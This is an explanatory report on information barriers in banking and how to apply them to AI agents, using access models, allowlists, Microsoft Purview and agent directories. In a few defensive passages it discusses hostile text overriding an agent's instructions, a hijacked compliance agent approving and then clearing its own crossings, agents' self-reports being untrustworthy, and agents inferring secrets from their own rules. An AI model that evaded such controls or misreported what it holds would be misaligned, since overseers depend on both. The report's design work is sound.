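A restricted list names companies whose securities the firm's staff may not trade or recommend, or may trade only with permission. Staff have to see the list, or at least encounter its restrictions, to obey it. But they can then infer that the firm may hold inside information about a listed company. A watch list also names companies about which the firm holds inside information, but only compliance and a few others may read it. Trading continues as normal, and compliance checks the trades for signs of a leak.

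In the Norvik bid, a bank might use the lists as follows.

| Day | Event | What compliance does | What the trading side can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A client hires the bank to help it bid for Norvik | Adds Norvik to the watch list | Nothing |
| 12 | A trader buys an unusual number of Norvik shares | Checks the trader's contacts with the advisory side | Nothing, if compliance is discreet |
| 20 | The shipping specialist joins the team | Records the crossing and bars him from trading Norvik | Colleagues may notice that he has gone quiet |
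| 40 | The client announces the bid | Moves Norvik to the restricted list | Little that the announcement does not say |

If compliance had put Norvik on the restricted list on day 1, every trader would have had a hint for 40 days that it might be in a secret deal. Suppose the bank trades the shares of 2,000 companies and is secretly advising on deals that involve 10 of them. A company picked at random has a 0.5% chance of being in a secret deal. If the restricted list holds those 10 and 40 others listed for unrelated reasons, a company picked from the list has a 20% chance, which is 40 times as high.

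The bank could add harmless names to hide the real ones. Adding another 150 lowers the chance to 5%, but the bank then has to stop or limit trading in those companies just to hide the real names. It could also keep a name on the list after the deal ends, so that removals reveal less than additions.

A watch list avoids the hint but doesn't stop anyone from trading. The trader who bought on day 12 may have made an innocent choice or may have overheard something in a lift, but he already has the shares by the time compliance finds out. A leak of the watch list would also be very damaging, because the list collects every secret deal in one place. An agent system can have the same weakness in its policy files. If a trading agent's own settings contain a rule against contacting "norvik-bid-model", the agent can learn from the rule what it was supposed to hide, so the bank has to keep the rule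 where the agent can't read it. A refusal can reveal just as much, so it matters whether the system answers "not found" or "forbidden".

### When permission depends on history

Neither list deals well with people who may work for any client but not for two competitors. A consultant might advise either of two shipping companies, but once she has seen the confidential plans of one, she must not see the other's. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, gave this practice a mathematical form that a computer can enforce.

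Their model files each confidential document under the company it concerns and groups competing companies into a "conflict class". For each user, the computer keeps a history, H, of the companies whose documents that user has read. The user may read about company *c* if *c* is already in H, or if H contains no company from *c*'s conflict class. So a user can read about at most one company in each class. The rule does not apply to public documents, or to documents disguised so that nobody can identify the company.

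Suppose the bank's clients include two shipping companies, Norvik and Halden, and three insurers, Berg, Lund and Dahl. The translation agent starts with an empty history.

| Request | Answer | History afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read a Norvik contract | Permitted | Norvik |
| Read a Berg contract | Permitted | Norvik, Berg |
| Read a Halden contract | Refused, because of Norvik | Norvik, Berg |
| Read a Lund contract | Refused, because of Berg | Norvik, Berg |
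| Read another Norvik contract | Permitted | Norvik, Berg |

If the first request had been about Halden, the agent could have kept reading about Halden but would have lost access to Norvik. There are 3 × 4 = 12 possible histories, since the agent may have read about Norvik, Halden or neither, and about one of three insurers or none. No fixed list of permitted companies gives the same result. A list with both shipping companies allows the conflict, and a list with only Norvik blocks access to Halden even when the agent has read nothing. Fixed rules between groups, such as those in Microsoft's barrier product for its office software, have this limitation.

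The read rule alone doesn't stop agents from passing on secrets. For example, one agent may have read about Norvik and Berg, and another about Halden and Berg, which the rule permits. If the first agent copies Norvik's prices into a Berg document and the second agent reads it, the second agent learns the prices of Halden's competitor. Brewer and Nash therefore added a write rule. A user may write to company *c*'s documents only if the read rule permits access to *c* and the user has read no confidential documents about any other company. Under this rule, the first agent could not have written to the Berg document, because it had read Norvik's confidential documents.

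It could not have written to the Norvik file either, and Sandhu (1992) objected to this restriction in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*. Under the model, a consultant with two clients in unrelated industries can read both sets of documents, but then she can never again write a report for either. Sandhu attributed the problem to treating a person and the programs running on her behalf as one thing. He would let the consultant open a session that can read and write only Norvik documents, close it, and open another for Berg. A program in the Norvik session cannot copy anything to Berg, even if it contains hidden malicious code.

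The consultant still remembers Norvik's prices when she writes for Berg. Sandhu assumes that she will not use them, as her employer would have to if she worked on paper, and his scheme guards only against the programs. Brewer and Nash's stricter rule does not need that assumption, but it makes ordinary work nearly impossible. Sandhu also showed that the standard military scheme of security labels can express their policy, which they had denied, by using labels that name at most one company from each conflict class. But a person's label has to grow as she reads, so his scheme still depends on what she has already read.

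Which rule suits agents depends on what they remember between jobs. Under Brewer and Nash's write rule, returning a finished translation to a client's file counts as writing, so the bank would need five translation agents, one for each company. Under Sandhu's sessions, the bank needs only one program, which it starts afresh for each company. This is safer with an agent than with the consultant, because an agent that starts with an empty memory has forgotten the last job. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, or if all its sessions can search one shared store, the sessions are not really separate and the stricter rule should apply. The agent's history must also include what other agents have told it, because a summary of a Norvik document gives it Norvik's secrets even if it has never opened one.

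Somebody also has to draw up the model's conflict classes, and new conflicts can appear suddenly. A shipping company and a pension fund do not compete until both decide to bid for Norvik. By then one agent may have read the plans of both, and restricting what it reads later will not undo that.

### Do the barriers leak?

Most of what regulators have published concerns the quality of the controls, not the number of leaks. The *Staff Summary Report on Examinations of Information Barriers* (2012), which gives the views of the SEC's staff and not of the SEC itself, reviewed broker-dealers' practices under Section 15(g). The staff's concerns included informal, undocumented conversations between people who held inside information and people who could profit from it, and a lack of checks on senior executives above the wall. These concerns are what one would expect, since a barrier that allows informal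 conversations lets people get inside information by asking for it.

More recent evidence from the UK is not much more encouraging. In October 2026 the FCA named information barriers as one of the recurring weaknesses among firms in private markets, which deal in investments not traded on public exchanges. According to Akin's *September 2026* (2026), a law firm's digest of new regulation, the FCA sent a questionnaire to a broad sample of firms and then visited a selected group to see how their arrangements worked in practice. The best firms combined physical, organisational and system-based separation with active monitoring, and put chaperones in discussions that risked crossing a barrier. Travers Smith's *Divided Loyalties?* (2026) reports that other firms relied too much on staff judgement, general training and informal safeguards, and couldn't demonstrate how they kept confidential information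 secure. These firms did not necessarily leak information, and the review does not show how often leaks occurred.

The SEC's case against Virtu shows how a firm can claim to have an information barrier without enforcing it. Virtu executes orders for large investors and also trades for itself, so its own traders could profit from knowing what its customers were buying. In a 2023 complaint, the SEC alleged that for about 15 months from January 2018, practically anyone at the firm could open a database of customers' trades using generic usernames and passwords that employees shared widely. The SEC also alleged that Virtu was telling customers during this time that it had barriers to protect their information. The access allegation did not depend on showing that traders had used the data. Groups of AI agents often run under one shared service account, which creates a similar problem, because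 a directory cannot apply different rules to agents it can't distinguish.

Economists look for leaks by searching for trades that seem too well timed. Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information Flows Within Financial Conglomerates*, studied mutual funds that belonged to the same groups as banks. They found that the funds increased their holdings in companies after the affiliated bank lent to them, in a way that suggested the funds had learned something from the lenders. Seyhun (2008), in *Insider Trading and the Effectiveness of Chinese Walls in Securities Firms*, also concluded that the walls let information through.

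Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) disagree. In *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, they looked for well-timed trades by investment banks and their clients where the bank had advised on a takeover, underwritten a share issue or made a loan, and they found little sign of trading on inside information. They used trading records that identify the broker, which are more detailed than the periodic holdings reports that much of this research relies on. Their evidence does not easily distinguish between two explanations: the barriers work, or people with inside information avoid trading through the bank it came from because the records would implicate them.

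Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, in *Know Your Customer*, had still better data, from German supervisors. They matched banks' individual trades with a register of loans to see how each bank traded the shares of its own borrowers. In the two weeks before good news about a borrower, the lending banks tended to build up positions that would gain from it. Before bad news they did the opposite, and in both cases they unwound the positions soon afterwards. The pattern held for unscheduled events, and the researchers found that expertise in an industry or a company, such as a shipping lender's knowledge of shipping, did not explain it.

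The German study is the most persuasive of the four, and it need not contradict Griffin and colleagues. It covers banks trading with their own money in the shares of their borrowers, while much of the American study concerns clients trading on what a bank might have told them. Information may well pass between a bank's departments more often than it reaches clients. Nearly every large bank has a barrier, so the studies lack a good comparison group without one. Their results show that some information gets through, but not how much the barriers keep back.

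### What a bank can reuse for its agents

Much of the protection in finance comes from the threat of punishment. A trader knows that he may lose his job, his licence or his liberty if he uses a secret. An agent has no career to protect, so telling it that misusing information is illegal only adds one more instruction that hostile text may override. KPMG's sworn statements have no useful equivalent for agents either. If an agent reports that it holds no confidential information about Norvik, the bank learns very little and should search the agent's memory instead.

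The technical controls transfer much better, and some become more effective. KPMG could not erase what its accountants remembered, but the bank can erase an agent's stored memory and check that it is gone. The bank can also give each side its own servers, credentials and document stores, and record every message between them. Those records help with part of Lord Hope's worry about proving a leak afterwards, but they won't settle every case, because a question that gives away a secret can look harmless.

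Wall-crossing procedures suit agents well. An agent that needs help from the other side of the barrier can send compliance a request that contains no secrets. Compliance can then let two named agents contact each other for one task, with permission that expires when the task ends. The agent that crossed needs its memory of the task erased before it returns to its usual work, which a bank cannot do with a shipping specialist who crosses the wall.

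AI agents can also have a chaperone, in the form of a program that reads messages between the two sides before delivering them. This program sits above the wall, so somebody has to check it. Travers Smith reports that the stronger firms in the FCA's review separated the compliance staff who took part in live decisions from those who assessed them later. The bank's single compliance agent does both jobs, so an attacker who took it over could approve a bad crossing and then clear it in the later review. A second compliance agent that could read the records but not message either side would make that harder.

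The legal protection is less certain. The FCA's rule on knowledge depends on whether any of the "relevant individuals" involved acted with the information, which made sense when only people could act for a firm. If a trading agent obtains the advisory side's figures and buys Norvik shares, there may be no individual who had the information. The bank would be unwise to count on that as a defence, because the rule protects a firm only when the ignorance results from a wall it has established and maintained, and here the wall has failed.

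## Should a policy list the agents that are allowed or those that are blocked?

A bank that keeps a wall between its agents has to write down who may contact whom, by listing either the permitted agents or the forbidden ones. An allowlist L permits the agents in L and no others, while a blocklist B permits every agent except those in B. For one of the six trading agents, L would contain the other five trading agents and the two shared ones, and B would contain the four advisory agents.

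As long as no agent joins or leaves, an allowlist and a blocklist permit the same contacts. The blocklist is just shorter, with 48 entries for the whole bank compared with 84. The results differ when an unanticipated agent joins, because it is on neither list, so the allowlist blocks it and the blocklist lets it through.

### The case for default deny

Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic argument for listing what is permitted in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), crediting the principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. They argued that designers should have to justify granting access rather than denying it, because in a large system they will fail to think carefully about some objects. They also argued that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse somebody who should have access, which people quickly detect, while a faulty mechanism for excluding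 people tends to let somebody in, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". Levchenko (2017) reprinted the passage in *CSE 127*, for a university security course.

Suppose the bank adds a seventh trading agent before anyone edits a list. The new agent forms 24 ordered pairs with the 12 existing agents. Sixteen of these are legitimate: 12 with other trading agents and 4 with the shared agents. The other 8 cross the barrier.

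| | Blocklist, not yet edited | Allowlist, not yet edited |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs open | 24 | 0 |
| Wrongly open | 8 | 0 |
| Wrongly closed | 0 | 16 |
| Who notices | Probably nobody | The new agent's developers, when its work fails |

The allowlist makes twice as many errors, so it is better only if its errors do less damage or end sooner. Suppose the developers complain and get the missing pairs opened within a day, while the wrongly open pairs stay open until a review 90 days later. The allowlist then causes 16 pair-days of missing contact, and the blocklist allows 720 pair-days of forbidden contact. The blocklist would be better only if a day of forbidden contact did less than 1/45 of the damage of a day of missing contact, which seems unlikely for a bank with a secret bid to protect.

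This result depends heavily on the complaint arriving within a day. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument works well for a person who can't open a file and telephones the help desk. An agent that can't find the translation agent may not know there is anything to complain about. Microsoft describes a similar problem in Agent 365, its product for managing agents. When a policy against data loss blocks an agent's action, the agent is unaware of it, so Microsoft tells the agent's owner to monitor the policy.

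If the missing pairs also lasted 90 days, they would come to 1,440 pair-days, and the allowlist would be better only if a day of forbidden contact did more than twice the damage of a day of missing contact. The bank would probably still choose the allowlist, but its advantage would be much smaller. The bank should therefore log every refusal and have somebody read the log. Better still, it could refuse to start an agent until an administrator has assigned it to a side.

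### Errors that default deny doesn't prevent

The argument from mistakes applies to agents that somebody left off a list. Adding an agent by mistake has the opposite effect, because a blocklist then prevents a legitimate contact, which somebody may complain about, while an allowlist permits a forbidden one without anyone being alerted. Allowlists are likely to collect mistaken entries over time, since people ask for additions when their work fails and have no reason to ask for removals.

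An agent that changes sides causes the same errors under an allowlist as under a blocklist, because no new agent has joined. If one of the bank's six trading agents moves to the advisory side and nobody edits the lists, it can still exchange messages with its five former colleagues, who are now across the barrier, but not with its four new ones. Counting each direction separately, 10 pairs are wrongly open and 8 are wrongly closed.

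Massacci, of the University of Trento, questions whether refusing access is always safe. In his account, the principle assumes that "denied access" is a safe state. A system based on positive permissions returns to that state whenever a request fails, so on that assumption its failures are safe. The assumption can be false at the bank. If the compliance agent needs to tell the new trading agent to stop buying Norvik shares but the two are not allowed to communicate, the purchases continue.

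*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. The example also supports Massacci's doubt, since a door that stayed shut during a fire would keep thieves out but trap the people inside. The bank can deal with this by making contact with compliance a condition of starting any agent. That opens 2 of the new agent's 24 pairs and leaves the other 22 closed.

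### When a blocklist is the better choice

A blocklist works only while the blocked agent keeps its name. If agent x is blocked and returns as y, it gets through. This can happen without bad intent, as when a developer replaces an advisory agent with a new version under a new name that isn't on the trading agents' blocklists. Under an allowlist, y can't contact anyone until someone adds it, unless it has stolen the credential of an agent already on the list.

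A blocklist is more useful when new identities are harder to get, because a blocked agent can return under a new one. If a person has to check documents before registering an agent, an offender can't return often. If agents can open accounts for themselves in seconds, a blocklist will stop only careless or honest ones.

A blocklist is still the better choice on some open networks. In a marketplace where 10,000 agents from many companies offer services and 20 are known to send spam, somebody would have to vet 9,980 agents to build an allowlist. If 2 of the next 1,000 newcomers are spammers, a blocklist lets both in until somebody reports them, while an allowlist makes 998 honest agents wait for approval. The allowlist is worth having only if one spammer does more than 499 times the damage of making one honest agent wait. Spam rarely does that much damage, and a business that turned away every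 stranger would lose its new customers. Email has the same problem, which is why most businesses accept messages from unknown senders and filter out the bad ones.

The bank's barrier is different because the bank has only 12 agents to vet and could lose the Norvik deal through a single leak. Also, no one could recognise the advisory agents on a trader's blocklist by bad behaviour.

The bank can still add a blocklist for emergencies, which overrides its allowlists. If an attacker takes over the translation agent, an administrator has to close 22 pairs at once. With allowlists alone, the administrator would have to edit the lists of all 12 agents. One blocklist entry closes all 22 pairs immediately.

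### Details that break policies

An empty allowlist should permit nobody. But a programmer may write the check as "if the list has entries, look for the agent in it", and then an empty list permits everybody. An administrator who tries to lock down an agent by deleting its last permitted contact would instead open it to every other agent. A policy format should distinguish between an empty list, a missing list and an explicit entry for "everyone", and should refuse contact in the first two cases.

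A policy that contains both permissions and prohibitions needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Suppose the bank forbids contact between the two sides and then lets the Norvik bid agent consult one shipping agent on the trading side for a week. If prohibitions always take precedence, the exception never takes effect. If permissions always take precedence, the emergency block on the translation agent doesn't work, because that agent is still on every agent's allowlist. If the more specific rule takes precedence, the exception works, but so does one from last year that nobody deleted. Some systems apply the first rule that matches, so a new rule at the top of the file can override any rule below it.

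The bank could sensibly check emergency blocks first, then named exceptions with expiry dates, then the rules for each side, and refuse anything these don't cover. This order matters more than the software's convention, as long as the administrator knows the convention and can arrange the rules to suit it.

A rule can also apply in only one direction. If an administrator forbids advisory agents to contact trading agents but not the reverse, 24 of the 48 pairs that should be closed remain open. Even a deliberate one-way rule is a poor way to keep a secret, because both the question and the reply can reveal information. One-way rules are more suitable for oversight. For instance, the bank may want compliance to be able to start a conversation with any agent without letting every agent interrupt compliance.

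A wildcard matches every name of a certain form, so how well it works depends on who chooses the names. A trading agent's blocklist might contain "advisory-*", which matches any name that begins with "advisory-". This would miss "norvik-bid-model", the advisory agent that most needs hiding. On an allowlist, "trading-*" would admit any agent whose developer gave it a name beginning with "trading-". A wildcard on an allowlist is safe only if somebody checks the names when agents register.

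Writing rules for groups rather than individual agents avoids many of these problems. If the bank writes its rules for the advisory side and the trading side, a new trading agent that joins the right group immediately gets its 16 legitimate contacts and none of the 8 forbidden ones, under either kind of list. When an agent moves sides, changing its group corrects all 18 errors at once. The choice between an allowlist and a blocklist then matters mainly for agents that belong to no group. The bank also needs to protect the group records, because anyone who can edit an agent's group can move it across the barrier.

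### Microsoft Purview as a working example

Microsoft Purview Information Barriers applies group rules of this kind to people who use Teams (chat and meetings), SharePoint (shared document sites) and OneDrive (file storage). Microsoft names the financial industry as the main reason for the product. According to Microsoft's *Get started with information barriers*, an administrator sorts users into segments by account details such as department, then writes policies for those segments. A block policy prevents a segment from communicating with the segments it lists, while an allow policy lets a segment communicate only with those it lists. Each segment can have only one policy, which avoids many conflicts.

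If its agents were ordinary Purview users, the bank could create three segments: Advisory, Trading and Shared. One block policy would stop Advisory from communicating with Trading, and a second would stop Trading from communicating with Advisory. Shared would need no policy. These two policies would produce the 84 permitted pairs.

The bank could instead write allow policies, but each list would have to include the segment's own name. Taken literally, a policy that lets Trading communicate only with Shared would also block the 30 pairs of agents within Trading. Microsoft's examples don't always include the segment's own name. The policies for a Manufacturing segment list Manufacturing, but one for Research lists only Sales.

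Microsoft recommends block policies for most scenarios to keep the user experience consistent. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice. Block policies are reasonable in a company where nearly everyone needs to talk and only two or three departments must stay apart, but Microsoft's reason is convenience, and a bank with more to lose should give convenience less weight.

The advice also can't apply to every organisation. Microsoft's *Use multi-segment support in information barriers* describes a mode in which a user can belong to up to 10 segments and every policy must be an allow list. Two users may communicate if they share a segment. A user in segments 1 and 2 can't contact a user in 3 and 4, but a third user in 2 and 4 can contact both, and so could relay messages between them.

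This mode suits the bank's shared agents well. The bank would put compliance and translation in both Advisory and Trading, and write one policy for each segment that allows communication within it, which again permits the same 84 pairs. But adding a segment can only widen a user's contacts, because the mode has no block policies to narrow them. If somebody later put all 12 agents in an "All agents" segment and wrote a policy allowing communication within it, all 48 forbidden pairs would be allowed to communicate.

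### Why Purview needs a second policy

Microsoft says that each policy works in one direction only, so an administrator who wants to separate two segments has to write two policies. Both are needed because, according to Microsoft's overview, the product supports only two-way restrictions. An organisation can't, for example, let its marketing staff contact its traders while forbidding the traders to contact marketing.

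Microsoft's own example seems to break this requirement. At the fictional company Contoso, Sales may communicate with Manufacturing, but Manufacturing may communicate only with HR and Marketing. A user on Microsoft's Tech Community forum complained that allow policies don't work as described unless the other side has a matching block policy. That is what a reader would expect from the overview, though one complaint isn't a test.

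The same user objected that Microsoft's example of two schools contains no rule forbidding contact between them. The objection appears mistaken, because the example uses the mode in which two people can communicate only if they share a segment, so a student at one school and a teacher at the other can't communicate even without such a rule. The confusion is understandable because Microsoft says the first school's policy won't prevent its members from communicating with the second school. An administrator should write both policies and then test contact from each side.

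### Users outside every segment

The new agent's problem also arises in Purview when an account belongs to no segment, perhaps because nobody filled in its department. According to Microsoft, whether users inside the barriers can see that account depends on which version of the product the organisation runs, the oldest of which is called "Legacy".

| Mode | Under a block policy | Under an allow policy |
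|---|---|---|
| Legacy | Visible | Hidden |
| Single-segment | Visible | Visible |
| Multi-segment | No block policies | Visible |

In the newer modes, even an allow policy doesn't hide accounts that belong to no segment. If the bank's new trading agent had an empty department field, all four advisory agents could see it. Microsoft's training course teaches that allow policies hide such accounts, so an administrator who took it might expect protection that the newer modes don't provide.

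*Control 1.22*, an independent guide to information barriers for AI agents at financial firms, says that users without a segment bypass the barriers. It advises firms to assign everyone who handles inside information to a segment, and to take the details that define segments from the personnel system instead of editing them by hand. Hand-edited records become inaccurate, and the barrier then fails without warning.

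Some parts of the product do refuse newcomers by default. In the newer modes, users without a segment get an empty address list in Exchange, Microsoft's email service, so a new user may see nobody there but still be visible to others elsewhere. A SharePoint site in "explicit" mode is stricter still, because a multi-segment user needs both permission to open it and at least one of the site's segments.

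Administrators also need to avoid creating a blocklist by accident, since Purview lets them define a segment by whom it excludes. Microsoft's example is "NotSales", which includes everyone who isn't in Sales. An allow policy that listed this segment would automatically allow any newcomer outside Sales, just as a blocklist of Sales would.

### Discoverability, delays and gaps

Purview has a separate setting for whether people can find one another. By default, users whom a policy keeps apart don't see each other in the people picker, the search box for choosing a colleague. In the newer modes, an administrator can turn this restriction off with a command given in Microsoft's *Manage information barriers policies*. A trader could then find the name "norvik-bid-model" by searching, though the policy would still prevent contact. The command doesn't specify a segment, so the bank apparently couldn't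 show names in one department and hide them in another.

Policies also don't take effect immediately. After an administrator applies them, Microsoft says to allow 30 minutes for the process to start, and the system then handles about 5,000 accounts an hour. The bank's 12 agents would wait about half an hour, while a company with 100,000 accounts would wait more than 20 hours. Half an hour may be acceptable for people, but agents can exchange many messages in that time. If the administrator stops the process, Microsoft says the stop takes 30 to 35 minutes to begin and doesn't undo changes already made.

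Switching from a block policy to an allow policy can open a gap in the barrier. In the web portal, Microsoft requires the administrator to delete the old policy and create a new one. The old policy has to be inactive before it is deleted, and a segment can't have two policies, so the segment has no policy until the new one takes effect. The bank should instead use Microsoft's command that changes the existing policy directly.

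When a new policy separates two people, Microsoft Purview makes their existing chat read-only, and people removed from a group chat can still see the old messages. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a system that stores a permission must update its copy whenever the permission changes. Purview mostly does this for membership, but Teams groups that existed before the barriers start in an "open" mode, in which no policies apply until an administrator changes the mode.

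The barriers don't cover some channels. Purview can't restrict email, so Microsoft suggests separate rules in Exchange. IDM's *Information Barriers Leave an Email Gap* reports a test by the consultancy FTI in which Purview blocked contact in Teams once the policies had spread through the system, but firms still needed separate email controls. The barriers also didn't cover conversations hosted by outside organisations. Microsoft's *Information Barriers enforcement for same‑tenant users in external group chats* (2026) announced that, from June 15, 2026, Teams would apply them between colleagues in outside group chats, calls and meetings, but would at first leave existing outside conversations unchanged.

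### Does Purview cover AI agents?

The answer depends on the identity an agent uses. Microsoft distinguishes agents that act on behalf of a user, agents that act as an application, and agents that have their own user identity. It says that information barriers govern the third kind just as they govern people, as part of a May 2026 preview of Agent 365.

This claim is worth testing before anyone relies on it. Microsoft's list of 11 Purview features for Agent 365 doesn't include information barriers, though the list may only cover other kinds of control. According to the same documentation, Purview's audit log records messages between agents, but its data-loss policies can block only traffic between agents and people. The bank could therefore find a leak between two agents in the log but be unable to stop it with those policies.

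*Control 1.22* says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, inherits the barriers of the user it acts for. The guide says that agents built with Copilot Studio also inherit the user's barriers in Teams chats, but not on a website. The guide is useful as a list of things to test, but not as proof, because it also says that the barriers cover email, which Microsoft's documentation contradicts. Microsoft's notes on Teams say that version 1 of the barriers doesn't support ordinary bots' activity notifications, but that doesn't settle whether a bot could carry a message across a barrier.

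Channel Agents, a Microsoft preview feature, give a Teams channel an assistant with knowledge of its messages, files and meetings. Microsoft warns that these agents may gather context that crosses information barriers. When someone adds one to a meeting, it summarises the transcript, and users have 24 hours to approve or reject the summary. If nobody does either, the agent adds the summary to its knowledge and can use it to help any member of the channel, including people who weren't at the meeting. A bank that wants default deny would need the agent to discard any summary that nobody approves.

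Even complete coverage in Teams would leave out agents that contact each other directly. A message that a trading agent sends to an advisory agent over A2A doesn't pass through Teams, so Purview's checks on Teams chats won't stop it. The bank would also have to enforce the same policy in its own directory and wherever its agents receive messages.

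## How do agent directories decide what each agent can find?

The bank can apply its barrier in a directory only if the directory returns different results to different agents for the same search. Some directories already do this. Others check only that the agents they list are genuine, which would not stop a trading agent from finding the Norvik bid.

### The steps of a filtered search

Suppose one of the bank's trading agents searches for help with valuing ships. A directory that enforces the barrier would take four steps:

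1. It authenticates the asker, using a credential that other agents can't easily forge.
2. It works out the asker's permitted set. This agent belongs to the trading side, so the set contains its five trading colleagues and the two shared agents.
3. It compares the query with those seven records and no others.
4. It returns the matches, along with any scores or totals, which it calculates from the seven records alone.

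The directory has to get the asker's side from the asker's credential or the bank's own records. If it relied on the request for this, any agent could choose which agents it was allowed to find. A lookup by name needs the same check, because an agent that can't find "norvik-bid-model" by searching might still guess the name and ask for it.

### Why filter before matching?

A directory could instead search every record and remove the forbidden ones afterwards. Suppose it picks the three best matches for valuing ships, which are norvik-bid-model, another advisory agent, and a trading agent that tracks freight rates. It removes the two advisory agents and returns one result. The trading agent that ran the search usually gets three, so it can tell that two hidden agents match. By searching for different shipping companies by name, it might work out which one the bank's advisers are interested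 in.

Filtering after the search also gives the asker a worse answer. If the directory had filtered first, it would have returned the freight-rate agent and the next two best of the seven permitted agents. The loss is much greater in a large organisation. Suppose a directory lists 10,000 agents and an asker may see 1% of them. If the permitted agents are no more likely than the others to match, a search that takes the ten best matches and then filters them will return nothing about 90% of the time. To find ten permitted agents, the directory would have to check about 1,000 matches.

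A programmer can fix both problems by fetching more matches until the page is full and counting only the permitted ones. The results are then the same as if the directory had filtered first. But forbidden records still pass through the code between the match and the filter, which may include a log, a cache or a model that summarises the results. Filtering first is safer because it keeps forbidden records out of that code.

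Hidden records can still affect the scores of visible ones. Many search engines give more weight to rare words and calculate rarity across all records, including hidden ones. Each hidden record that mentions "Norvik" makes the word less rare, which slightly lowers the score of any visible record that mentions it. The bank can avoid this by keeping a separate index for each side. The advisory index would hold 6 records and the trading index 8, with the two shared agents in both.

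### What A2A provides

A2A leaves this kind of filtering to whoever runs the directory. Its standard way to find an agent is to fetch the agent's card, a file published at a fixed address on the agent's own web domain, so no search is involved. Ghumare reports that the file's name changed from agent.json to agent-card.json in July 2025, so software written from older guides looks for the wrong file. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that publish a card, but only ten whose card a conformant client can read.

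Ghumare advises developers to keep the card public, since new clients can't discover an agent if they need a token to read its card. This advice suits an agent looking for customers but not norvik-bid-model. The A2A Project lets an operator require authentication at the card's address or accept requests only from certain networks. Some products already restrict access. Elastic's *Get A2A agent card*, for example, requires the caller to have a read privilege, though the privilege appears to cover the whole agent-building feature, not a particular agent.

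An agent can also have two cards, a public one and a fuller "extended" one for authenticated clients. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the request that fetches the extended card. The bank's translation agent could describe itself in general terms on the public card and list its legal specialities on the extended one. But trading and advisory agents can both authenticate, so to keep the two sides apart, the translation agent would also have to check which client is asking.

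The extended card doesn't hide the agent either, because anyone can still read the public card, which may include a flag showing that an extended one exists. The extended card may also contain nothing extra. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* describes one that is identical to the public card.

A directory suits the bank better, because it can tailor the card to whoever is asking or leave the agent out of the results.

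### A common search interface, but no common barrier

A2A still prescribes no standard interface for directories. The A2A Project's documentation said so in 2025 and again in March 2026, when version 1.0 of the protocol became final. Ghumare's August 2026 guide mentions registries only as another place where clients can get agent cards.

The closest thing to a standard is a separate draft from people at Google, GoDaddy, Microsoft and Hugging Face. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (ARD), by Bu, Courtney and colleagues (2026), defines how software can catalogue and search for agents, tools and other services across many directories. It includes one request for searching and another for listing agents. A search result can include a relevance score, and the response can refer the asker to other directories. API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* notes that the proposal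 has no foundation, charter or working groups.

Software that supports ARD is also incomplete. AGNTCY (2026), an open-source project, calls its directory a reference implementation of ARD, but in June 2026 the directory supported the list request and not yet the search request.

ARD would not give the bank an information barrier, even if every directory adopted it. According to AGNTCY, ARD leaves storage and identity to whoever implements it. Given the same search from a trading agent, one ARD directory could hide the advisory agents while another listed them all. Directories also need to filter scores and referrals, since a referral to a directory called "advisory-deals" would reveal much of what the first directory had hidden.

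AGNTCY's own directory adds controls, mostly to verify that a record is genuine and unaltered. Its most useful feature for the bank may be that the last step of publishing, which announces a record to other directories, is optional. The bank should skip that step for its internal agents.

### Microsoft Entra's collections

For a time, Microsoft offered something much closer to Purview's segments for agents. When an agent searched the Entra registry, the registry returned only the agents that its rules on collections allowed. Microsoft's documentation describes three types of collection:

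| Collection | Effect on discovery |
|---|---|
| Global | Any agent with an Entra identity could find its members |
| Custom | An administrator set the boundary, for example so that only members could find one another |
| Quarantined | Its members couldn't find other agents or users |

The bank could have put its advisory agents in one custom collection, its trading agents in another, and the two shared agents in the global collection. Every agent could then have found compliance and translation, but those two could not have found the agents in the custom collections, so 64 of the 84 permitted pairs would have worked. This would be enough for translation, which mostly answers requests, but compliance has to be able to find every agent. If the bank could have put both shared agents in each custom collection instead, all 84 pairs would have worked.

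According to Microsoft's description, quarantine limited what an agent could find. That limit alone would not stop others from finding the agent or stop it from using addresses it already had. An administrator who suspected the translation agent would have wanted all three restrictions. Administrators also had to assign agents to collections by hand, which is a likely source of mistakes. The preview limited each collection to 100 agents.

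Microsoft had announced that it would remove the registry page from Entra on May 1, 2026. Semperis, a security company, reports that the page is gone and that the registry is now part of Agent 365. The registry is now an inventory where administrators can see who owns an agent and what tools and data it uses, choose which people may install or use it, and block it.

Unlike collections, these controls mostly govern which people can use an agent, not which agents can find one another. Microsoft says in its FAQ that the capabilities introduced with the Entra registry continue to exist, but it lists only agent identities, registration and governance. It names no replacement for collections there or in the retirement notice. A bank that relied on collections should assume it has lost this barrier unless a test shows otherwise.

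The change may also require the bank to register its agents again. According to Microsoft's notice, a new programming interface will replace the old one, and agents registered through the old one will need to be re-registered. The bank should then check each agent's visibility, since the old restrictions may not carry over to the new record.

### Two filters in the MCP Gateway Registry

In the Entra design, administrators set the boundaries. But the people who publish an agent often know better than an administrator how sensitive it is. MCP Gateway Registry's *Agent Visibility and Group-Based Access Control* describes an open-source directory that lets both limit who can see an agent. An administrator gives each group of users a scope, which lists the agents the group may see. A publisher can then restrict an agent to certain groups. A requester can see an agent only if both the scope and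 the publisher's restrictions allow it.

An asker can see only agents in its scope. It can see every public agent in that scope, but if a publisher has restricted an agent to certain groups, the asker must also belong to at least one of them.

The documentation illustrates this with a salary calculator published by a company's HR team. Alice is an engineer, Bob works in HR, and Carol belongs to a group that may only see a flight-booking agent. The administrator has given the engineering and HR groups a scope of "all" so that people don't have to ask for access to each new agent.

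| Asker | Scope | Flight booking (public) | Code reviewer (public) | Salary calculator (HR only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | All | Visible | Visible | Hidden by the publisher's list |
| Bob | All | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Carol | Flight booking | Visible | Hidden by her scope | Hidden by her scope |

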